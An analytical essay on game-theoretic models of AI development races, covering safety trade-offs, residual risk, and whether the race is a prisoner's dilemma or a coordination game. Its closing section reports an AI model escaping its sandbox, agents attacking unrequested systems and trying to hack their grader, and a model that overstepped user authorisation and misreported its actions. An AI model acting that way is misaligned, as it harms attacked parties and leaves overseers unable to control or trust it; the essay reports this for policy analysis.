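Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone. The chance of disaster, r, is therefore 1 − s, and the losers' safety levels don't affect it.

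Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity equals the critical risk, (W + L)/(W + D), which is the most risk a team would run to win instead of losing to a perfectly safe rival.

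Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by x. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can match its score only by cutting its own safety to s − x. Winning that way is worth s − x to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard has no reason to overtake if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − x

which simplifies to

s ≤ x/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so with a lead of x it chooses a safety level of x/e, or full safety if x is larger than e.

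| Leader's lead (x) | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Evenly matched teams always end in disaster, even if they dislike each other only a little. If e = 0.5 and one team starts out perfectly safe, losing to it is worth 0.5, so its rival would accept a 50% risk of disaster to win. But losing to a rival that runs a 50% risk is worth only 0.25, so the first team would now accept a 75% risk, and the teams keep undercutting each other until neither has any safety left. Neither team can then gain by being careful, because it would lose to a rival that was certain to cause a disaster.

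A worse disaster lowers e, which makes a team with a clear lead safer but has no effect on the safety of evenly matched teams. Similarly, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

### Why knowing more about a rival can add danger

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually matter more than cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

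| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In the first of these cases, a team with a capability of 1.5 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety of 0.75, because it will probably win anyway. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.4, it cuts its safety to 0.1. If it learns instead that the rival's capability is 0.4, it raises its safety to 1. Knowing a rival's capability therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer.

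When μ is large, most of the danger comes from close races. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. It becomes rare for both teams to be weak as μ grows. When both capabilities are known, two strong teams will also take big risks if they are close in capability.

Ignorance is safest in this model, but developers may no longer have that option. Armstrong and colleagues defended the case where teams don't know even their own capability. They argued that AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That was a fair description in 2013. By 2026 the leading companies were releasing models that any rival could test, although they could still hide their newest ones for a while.

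### How decisive a small lead is

The certain disaster between level teams depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, leave room for luck. In their model, a team whose score is ahead by z wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−mz))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the model turns into the earlier one.

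When the model includes luck, level teams no longer give up all their safety. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by mδ/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the gain is mδes/4. The loss is δ/2, because the team wins half the time and is then less safe. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(me). If this value is above 1, both teams choose full safety. The next table applies this result to level teams with e = 1.

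| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score lead of 0.1 | Safety level teams choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.04 | 96% |

Luck also changes the effect of information. In one set of simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, sharing both teams' capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when m is above about 6. Below that, level teams gain little by cutting corners, so finding out that they are level does less harm. Learning that it is far behind still discourages a team from gambling.

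They expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States began spending heavily and accepting more risk. If AI has followed the same path, openness about capabilities was a better idea early on than it is late in the race. However, nobody has measured m for AI, and a developer's belief that the next advance is certain could alone make it behave as if m were high.

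Their main historical example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet arsenal, and the US Air Force believed him. By 1961 the United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This is good evidence that a government will hurry if it wrongly thinks it is behind. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the main danger of a missile race isn't that a hasty winner's first test will go wrong.

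Companies that trail the leader in an AI race also train and release powerful systems, so they can do more harm than the 2013 model allows. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides' precautions affect the outcome, both sides take fewer. With e = 1, teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, may choose as little as half the safety they would if only the winner's safety mattered. Each team's caution still slows it just as much, but now reduces only part of the danger.

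### What the models of 2026 change

Armstrong and colleagues found that more competitors usually mean more danger. With e = 1, μ = 2 and all teams' capabilities known, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result with a model that holds the industry's total resources fixed. Splitting those resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to be worse off if anyone succeeds.

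In these models, each team sets its level of safety once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead lets safety knowledge build up over time. Its labs are passing through a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to reaching that endpoint. In this model, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%.

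Three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Racing cuts the dangerous period to about a quarter of its length but raises the average monthly danger more than a hundredfold. Putting more computing power into safety without slowing down helps much less. If every lab had to raise that share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in a race would still be about 54%.

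Gan separates two reasons for the haste: each lab bears only part of the harm it risks, and each wants to reach the market first. The desire to be first accounts for about 65% of the extra risk when full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% when it carries a 25% chance. These shares deserve some caution because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then made the contest just strong enough for three labs to choose that speed.

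More surprisingly, he finds that if every lab open-sourced its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. This seems to contradict the finding that level teams are the most dangerous, but level teams in the 2013 model can still pull ahead by cutting corners, while labs that share every discovery can't pull ahead at all. Real releases come late and leave things out, so they would have a weaker effect.

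Roussel and colleagues give each state two options. It can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or "pause", which means taking every precaution. A pausing state can still win. Their model differs from the 2013 one mainly in that a racing state can't go below 85% safety, so competition can't push both sides' safety to zero. They instead say it differs because the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning, but a larger D only lowers e, which the earlier model already allowed.

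For two level states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1 and L = 0), with the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, their formulas give these results:

- If D is below about 1.6, both race.
- If D is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to do whatever the other does, so both may race or both may pause.
- If D is above about 8.9, both pause.

When one state has a substantial lead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. For instance, with a lead of 0.2 and a D of 2, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. People seem to respond to this incentive. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices.

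Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can release an AI system now or test it first. If their systems are alike, each firm can learn from the other's release whether its own is safe, so each may wait for the other to take the risk. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. At still higher risk, neither firm releases, which is the right choice. These results depend on firms being able to withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe, a reasonable assumption for a faulty product but not for a system that has escaped its developer's control.

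### What a racer cannot do

In most of these models, a racer chooses its speed, its level of precaution or both. In RAND's model of a race between states, the only choice is whether to accelerate. Racers don't make demands of their rivals or threaten them. In Powell's model of force and risk, danger also comes from effort, but the defender can raise the risk until the challenger quits, which a team in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot do.

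A rival's fear still matters, but only through its effect on precautions. The e in the leader's formula describes how the laggard feels, because the leader only has to be fast enough that the laggard won't try to overtake it. If a laggard that is 0.3 behind comes to dread disaster more, so that its e falls from 1 to 0.5, the leader can take more care and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. The race still continues to the end with the same winner, whereas in a nuclear crisis the same increase in fear could make the more fearful side give way and end the danger.

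### When racers can watch each other and quit

Real developers follow each other's progress, and any of them could stop. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did. A model in which developers can't observe each other or quit could therefore make a race look more hopeless than it is.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. The danger rises with the more advanced firm's technology. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both eventually stop, but they may do so very late. In one version, they continue until the danger per year is as large as the yearly growth in profits from a firm's own progress. If that growth is 50%, they stop only when another year of development would carry about a 39% chance of disaster. One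 reason they stop so late is that a disaster costs them only their future profits.

Slow detection can remove even this limit. In one numerical example, where disaster would strike after a year of racing on average, racing forever is worth about 1.2 years of current profit to a firm, while a safe stop by both is worth 10 years. The race can continue forever only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. If firms notice sooner, both stop, because even a small chance that the rival notices in time makes stopping first worthwhile. Each would still rather stop second and keep a slightly larger lead, so the end of the race resembles a war of attrition.

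This optimistic result holds only if each firm knows that the other is rational. Suppose instead that each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, both may stop at once. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, rational firms race until disaster, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the news takes less than about seven months. So better information can make the race more dangerous, as in the 2013 model, but for a different reason.

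In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume, and can also deter each other from racing by threatening to race in return. Both firms keep to the pace of safety research, and if either goes faster, both race from then on. This threat is credible at moderate levels of risk, because a firm whose rival is racing does better by racing too. But it works only if a firm can't build a large lead in secret, because the longer a company keeps new models hidden, the more it gains before its rival responds.

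To model a demand, we also need a rival with something to give up and a reason to give it up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) includes both: the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. This is closer to the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis than to the threats that preceded it, because the laggard agrees in exchange for a reward rather than out of fear.

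A model that lets developers quit also needs to specify how much danger remains after they do. In *Racing to Ruin*, only further development is dangerous, so two firms that stop are safe and keep the profits from what they have built. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a system that is ahead of safety research stays dangerous during a pause until the research catches up.

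## How to work out what a side gains by backing down

A government that backs down in a nuclear crisis expects the danger to end. According to Dixit and colleagues, brinkmanship works only if the side that has been raising the risk can "go into reverse" very fast once its rival complies. Otherwise the rival gains nothing by complying.

They think this may have been a problem in 1962. After Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to carry out their air strike. General LeMay said, "We ought to just go in there today and knock 'em off." If the Soviet leaders had feared that Kennedy couldn't restrain men like LeMay, they would have had little reason to give in. The danger also took weeks to clear, because work on the missile sites continued for a few days and the two governments didn't settle the deal until 20 November.

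The problem is more serious in an AI race, because a developer that stops has little control over what its rivals do next.

### Adding residual risk to the formula

Powell's formula for critical risk leaves out residual risk, r0, the chance of disaster that remains after one side has backed down. The rule below adds r0. This rule does not come from a published model, but several published results are special cases of it.

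As in the formula for a challenger that may still lose the fight, r is the chance of disaster from pressing on, and q is the chance of winning if there is none. Pressing on is worth

(1 − r)[qW − (1 − q)L] − rD

A side that gives way suffers disaster with probability r0 and otherwise loses L, so giving way is worth

−(1 − r0)L − r0D

Pressing on is better when

(1 − r)q(W + L) > (r − r0)(D − L)

The left-hand side is the expected benefit of pressing on, which is the chance of winning without a disaster multiplied by how much better winning is than losing. The right-hand side is the expected harm, which is the extra risk of disaster multiplied by how much worse disaster is than losing. A side should therefore estimate how much risk it would remove by backing down, which may be a small part of the total risk.

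If r0 is 0 and q is 100%, the rule reduces to Powell's critical risk. If r0 equals r, the right-hand side is zero, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision and a side presses on if it has any chance of winning. If r0 is larger than r, the right-hand side is negative. A developer that believes its rival would be more reckless than itself is in this position, and a worse disaster makes it race harder.

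The table uses W = 1, L = 1, a 50% chance of winning and a 20% risk of disaster from pressing on. The benefit of pressing on is then 0.8.

| Residual risk | Danger removed by giving way | Gives way if D is above | If D = 10 | If D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points | 5 | Gives way | Gives way |
| 10% | 10 points | 9 | Gives way | Gives way |
| 15% | 5 points | 17 | Presses on | Gives way |
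| 19% | 1 point | 81 | Presses on | Gives way |
| 20% | None | Never | Presses on | Presses on |

With a residual risk of 15% and a D of 10, pressing on is worth −2 and giving way is worth −2.35, so pressing on is better. If D is 100, giving way is better, at about −15.9 compared with −20 for pressing on. If the disaster is bad enough, giving way can be worthwhile even when it removes only a small part of the danger.

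Residual risk also makes a rival bolder in an ordinary crisis. In Powell's starting case, where W and L are 1 and D is 10, a side would accept a risk of disaster of up to 18% rather than give way, if giving way made it safe. If giving way still left a 10% chance of disaster, it would accept a risk of up to 26%. A government that can't control its own generals therefore has a harder time frightening its opponent into a concession.

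### A model in which the size of the disaster cancels out

David Tan studies the case where r0 equals r. In his *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two states can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the game. The leader, which deploys first, pays a cost I. If the system is safe, the leader gets most of its value and the other state, the follower, gets a share S. If the system is unsafe, both states lose D. With W as the total value of the technology, the leader's payoff is

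(1 − r)(1 − S)W − rD − I

and the follower's is

(1 − r)SW − rD

The term −rD appears in both, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The two payoffs are equal when

W = I / [(1 − r)(1 − 2S)]

Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. Above it, each state would rather deploy than let its rival deploy. He also calculates a survival threshold, above which the leader expects to gain something from deploying:

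W = (I + rD) / [(1 − r)(1 − S)]

Suppose that deployment costs 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, D is 50 and the follower gets nothing. The preemption threshold is then 1.25 and the survival threshold is 13.75. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", where a state expects to lose by deploying but expects to lose more if its rival deploys instead.

If the technology is worth 10, for example, the leader's payoff is −3 and the follower's is −10. If D rises to 500, the payoffs fall to −93 and −100. The leader's payoff is 7 higher than the follower's in both cases. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race merely by convincing people that a larger one would be terrible. He instead proposes changing who receives the prize or who pays for unsafe deployment.

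A larger D widens the suicide region by raising the survival threshold, which reaches 126.25 when D is 500. More of the deployments that would have happened anyway are then expected to do harm. The larger D doesn't cause any new deployments, because the preemption threshold stays at 1.25.

Even a state with no competitor would deploy earlier than is best for both states, because it would ignore the other's losses. In the example with D at 50, a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until the technology was worth 26.25.

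The condition that Tan prints for the suicide region to exist is wrong. In the notation used here, it is

D > [(1 − r)(1 − 2S)W − I] / r

This contains W, although neither threshold does. Comparing the thresholds directly gives

D > SI / [(1 − 2S)r]

When the follower gets nothing, the region therefore exists however small the disaster is. The printed condition is then the condition for a technology of a particular value to fall below the survival threshold, not for the region to exist. The paper also reverses a sign when it states how the region changes with D. Neither mistake affects the cancellation or the conclusion that the region widens.

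### When each side thinks it is the safer one

Tan also considers a state that thinks its rival is less careful. If r is the risk from its own system and r0 the risk from its rival's, and the follower gets nothing, the advantage of deploying first is

(1 − r)W − I + (r0 − r)D

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". A very small difference between the two sides' risks can make it large. If D is 50 and a state's own risk is 20%, but it puts its rival's risk at 22%, its saviour premium is 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The state would be willing to deploy a system with no economic value just to stop its rival from deploying one.

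Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Elon Musk, for instance, presented xAI as a corrective to competitors whose systems he considered misaligned. Two developers can each believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong. Both would then race harder as they became more worried about disaster.

The term can also be negative. A developer that thinks its rival is more careful would be more willing to let the rival go first as D rises.

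### Whether waiting is as dangerous as deploying

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate after an attack. A state that decides not to strike first survives, so waiting is worth about 0. Here r is the chance that a first strike fails to destroy the rival's weapons. The value a state must expect from a successful strike before it attacks is

W = (I + rD) / (1 − r)

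which rises with D. This is the same as his survival threshold for AI when the follower gets nothing. The two cases differ only in whether a state that waits is safe.

Tan's contrast between AI and nuclear weapons holds for a stable nuclear balance but not for every nuclear crisis. In Ellsberg's calculation of when a government would launch a surprise attack, waiting was dangerous too.

It is also doubtful that waiting is as dangerous as Tan assumes in an AI race. He gives the follower the same r as the leader. In effect, if one state holds back, its rival deploys just as early and just as unsafely. His own model gives a reason to question this, because safety improves with research time. Suppose the rival would need another year, and a year of research would halve the risk from 20% to 10%. When the follower gets nothing, the preemption threshold for any residual risk is

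W = [I + (r − r0)D] / (1 − r)

| What happens if the state holds back | Residual risk | Threshold if D = 50 | Threshold if D = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody deploys | 0% | 13.75 | 126.25 |
| The rival deploys a safer system later | 10% | 7.5 | 63.75 |
| The rival deploys an equally unsafe system at once | 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| The rival deploys a slightly less safe system at once | 22% | 0 | Below 0 |

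The size of the disaster cancels in only one of the four rows. These figures also ignore the possibility that a state that waits could still deploy first later, which would make waiting more attractive. Tan accepts part of this point. He expects that the leader would go back to weighing its own gains and losses if reliable monitoring showed that a rival was far from deployment.

Another reason the race in his model isn't inevitable is that both states waiting can be stable. If the technology is worth 10, a state whose rival never deploys gets 0 by waiting and −3 by deploying, so each state should wait if it trusts the other to keep waiting.

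That trust could still collapse as the technology becomes more valuable. Each state might expect the other to deploy once the value passes 13.75, and so want to deploy slightly before then. The other can foresee this and plan to deploy even earlier, and this reasoning can repeat until both are ready to deploy near the preemption threshold.

Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a rival will accelerate by default. This assumption is more convincing for companies that are visibly competing than for the United States and China, since it is unclear whether the Chinese government is racing toward superintelligence.

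### What a rival does when it is left alone

A developer's decision to stop could change how its rival behaves. *Racing to the Precipice* provides an example, although the teams in that model can't quit. When e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1, the leader runs an 80% risk of disaster because it can't slow down without being overtaken. The laggard is certain to lose the race, and its expected payoff is 0.1. If the laggard could quit for good and prove it, the leader could be perfectly safe, and the laggard's payoff would rise to 0.5.

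This benefit depends on the leader having no other close competitor. If a third team were also 0.1 behind, the leader would hurry just as much. A company that drops out of a crowded field may therefore reduce the danger very little.

Residual risk also depends on whether only one system could cause a disaster or several could. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one state builds superintelligence, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk. They acknowledge that the loser might continue and build a dangerous system of its own.

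Suppose each of two developers would build a system with a 15% chance of causing disaster. If only the first system built can cause disaster, dropping out leaves the risk at 15%, so a developer has no reason to quit. If each system could independently cause disaster, the total risk is about 28% when both developers continue and 15% when one drops out. In this second case, if the gain from winning (W) and the loss from losing (L) are both 1 and the odds of winning are even, a developer should quit when the loss from disaster (D) is above about 6.7.

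Backing down from an AI race would reduce the danger of war more than the danger of losing control of AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race is extremely dangerous under the same assumptions used to justify it, which are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Under those assumptions, a race raises the risk of both war between great powers and loss of control. A state that stops racing gives its rival less reason to attack, but it can't prevent the rival from losing control of its own system.

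### Why people disagree about which game it is

Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or a coordination game depends on whether a side does better by racing when its rival holds back, and whether it does better by racing when its rival races. In a coordination game, each side wants to do whatever the other does. Holding back may remove a lot of danger in one case and only a little in the other.

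*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of building AGI first. A country that keeps the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both bear a cost, c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

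A country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains (0.5 − x)(W + L) from its better odds and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is an equilibrium for both countries to hold back.

When its rival accelerates, however, a country bears c whatever it does. So c cancels when the country compares its options, as D does in Tan's model, and accelerating is always better. It is therefore an equilibrium for both countries to race, however large c is.

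Abraham and colleagues note that the result could change if two countries accelerating created more risk than one. The next table shows how, using illustrative numbers. W and L are both 1 and x is 30%, so better odds are worth 0.4 in either comparison.

| Shared cost if one races | Shared cost if both race | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
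| 0.2 | 0.2 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 1 | Hold back | Race | Coordination game |
| 0.2 | 1 | Race | Hold back | Chicken |
| 1 | 2 | Hold back | Hold back | Neither races |

A threat to race is useful only in chicken, where a side that convinces its rival it will race can make the rival hold back, as in brinkmanship. In a prisoner's dilemma the rival will race anyway, and in a coordination game the threat gives the rival a reason to race too.

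An AI race could become a game of chicken if one developer racing alone were fairly safe but two racing each other were not. This is possible because a developer with no close rival has more time to test its systems, though nobody knows how much danger would remain.

### Why a lone pause removes so little risk

In the winner-takes-all case that Roussel and colleagues model, two equally capable states both race if D is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, each state prefers to do whatever the other does.

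The gap between these boundaries comes mostly from residual risk. A racing state has a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, and a pausing state has none. The figures below follow from Roussel and colleagues' formulas.

| What the rival does | Risk if the state races | Risk if it pauses | Chance of a safe win if it races | Chance of a safe win if it pauses | Pauses if D is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
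| Pauses | 12.3% | 0% | 69.5% | 50.0% | 1.6 |
| Races | 15.0% | 12.3% | 42.5% | 18.2% | 8.9 |

When its rival is pausing, a state that also pauses lowers its chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and its risk by 12.3. When its rival is racing, a state that pauses lowers its chance of a safe win by 24.3 points and its risk by only 2.7. The threshold in each case is the ratio of these two figures. The general rule gives the same thresholds if it assumes that a side still has some chance of winning when it holds back.

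A lone pause reduces the risk only because the pausing state might still win, and its system would be safe. In the RAND model, the shared cost is the same whether one country or both accelerate, so a country can't reduce it by holding back alone. A large enough D therefore makes both states pause in the first model, but both racing always remains possible in the RAND model.

### The argument that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma

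*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, uses a simpler model. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it, disaster follows with probability r. Otherwise, the builder gains W and the other side loses W. If both build it, each is equally likely to win.

Building alone is worth (1 − r)W − rD, which is worse than 0 if

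r > W / (W + D)

This is the critical-risk formula with L set to 0, because a side loses nothing by holding back if its rival does too. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. A stag hunt is a coordination game in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

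The post replies to people who think an agreement to stop is impossible. One of them, the commentator Hunter Ash, argued that deterrence could work only if the chance of disaster were "well north of 50%". In this model, that is true only if D is no larger than W. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. If they also think disaster would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, they should prefer a mutual pause to racing alone.

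A commenter objected that some decision-makers may value winning much more highly. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. The post's author thought few government officials reason this way but heads of AI companies might. This matters because the threshold depends entirely on how W compares with D, and nobody has measured either.

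The post is right that fear of disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but each side should still build if its rival does. A side that holds back while its rival builds faces the same risk r and gives up its chance of winning. Both sides racing therefore remains an equilibrium at any r below 100%.

In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong also compare the competition between the United States and China to a stag hunt. They argue that cooperation would, among other things, prevent mistakes such as overestimating the other side's threat or deploying AI recklessly in a conflict, so their case doesn't depend on superintelligence escaping human control.

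Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that developers are moving fast and say they are racing, but she denies that this settles the question. Going fast, she argues, is not clearly good for them even if they care only about themselves. In terms of the two comparisons, she doubts that racing is the best choice even against a rival that holds back.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a coordination game, this is true if each side expects the other to hold back. Restraint is the best choice regardless of what the rival does only if one side also removes much of the danger by holding back while the other does not.

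### How much trust restraint requires

In a coordination game, a side has to guess what its rival will do. In the LessWrong model, let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then the better choice when

p > (1 − r)W / (rD)

With W at 1 and r at 20%, the right-hand side is 4/D.

| D | Chance that the rival holds back must be above |
|---|---|
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 4% |
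| 1,000 | 0.4% |

If the rival is certain to race, no disaster is bad enough to make a side hold back alone. But if there is any chance that the rival will hold back, a large enough D makes restraint worthwhile. The cancellation in Tan's model therefore depends on certainty that the rival will race. Suppose a government thinks disaster would be 100 times as bad as winning would be good. Restraint is then worthwhile if it thinks its rival has a better than one in 25 chance of holding back.

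A worse disaster encourages a side to hold back only if that side recognises how bad it would be. Suppose one country in the RAND model thinks the shared cost is 1 and the other thinks it is 0.2. The less worried country will race whatever its rival does. The more worried country can foresee this and should race too, since holding back alone wouldn't reduce the danger. Abraham and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that both countries judge the risks and benefits in the same way.

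Countries may also be able to change pace later. In a repeated version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any round, and both countries can agree to hold back unless one accelerates, after which both will accelerate from then on. In the prisoner's dilemma in the earlier table, better odds are worth 0.4 and the shared loss is 0.2. If the chance of AGI arriving in any round is 10%, a country that accelerates first has better odds for only one round, which is worth 0.04 on average. Restraint can last because this gain is smaller than the loss of 0.2 the country brings on itself.

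The threat stops deterring acceleration when AGI is close. If the chance of arrival rises above 50% per round, one round of better odds is worth more than 0.2, and each country has reason to accelerate. This assumes that both paces bring the same benefits before AGI arrives. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the LessWrong post, made a similar objection to arms control for superintelligence in 2024. He argued that "breakout" would be too easy, because a side that was months behind might never catch up.

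Ash's strongest argument is also about timing. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its rival can retaliate if it uses them. If building superintelligence and using it are the same act, a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with once its rival succeeds. Restraint then depends on detecting a violation in time to respond.

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. Good verification would help most in a coordination game, where each country wants to hold back if it is confident the other will. It would help much less in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each country would race even with proof that its rival was holding back.

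## How to tell a risk run as a signal from a risk accepted for speed

A developer that rushes out an unsafe system creates the same danger whether it wants to frighten a rival or only to finish first, but its motive helps predict what it will do if the rival gives way. A developer that created the danger as a signal then has reason to stop, while one that accepted it for speed may use the extra time to be more careful but keeps building. Outsiders can't observe motives, so they have to judge from behaviour.

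### Four tests

A side using risk as a signal has to show its rival the danger, make clear what it wants, and stop taking the risk once it gets that. During the confrontation, it would also refuse to make the situation safer, even if doing so took no time or resources.

| Test | Risk as a signal | Risk accepted for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the side show its rival the danger? | Yes | Only if it has some other reason to |
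| Does it attach a demand? | Yes | No |
| What makes it stop? | The rival's concession | Winning, or evidence that the work is too dangerous |
| Does it take a free safety improvement? | No | Yes |

The American nuclear alert of October 1962 meets the first three tests for a signal: the Soviets could see it, it accompanied a demand, and it ended after they complied.

The test about free safety improvements works best for a single confrontation. Over a longer rivalry, even nuclear powers want fewer accidents. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States still relied on nuclear threats.

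Asking whether a company would stop taking a risk once its rivals complied may not distinguish a threat from an offer. A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do would also stop, but it is offering to hold back alongside them, while a side engaged in brinkmanship wants its rival to give something up.

If the tests give conflicting results, it helps to ask whether a side would create the same danger if its rival couldn't see it. A nuclear alert intended only to frighten an enemy would be pointless if the enemy couldn't see it, but a company trying to finish first would hurry just as much.

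### What OpenAI gave up for safety

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. In the resulting incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that graded their work, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

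OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited this incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

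The next month OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but its researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The model was worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). It was also more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

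OpenAI told the public about the danger but also held the model back. A company engaged in brinkmanship would have kept the October date and made sure its rivals knew about the test results. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have demanded anything from a competitor in return for the delay. The test about safety improvements is the clearest, because a company that will give up a product launch and a good deal of computing power for safety would surely accept an improvement that required no sacrifice.

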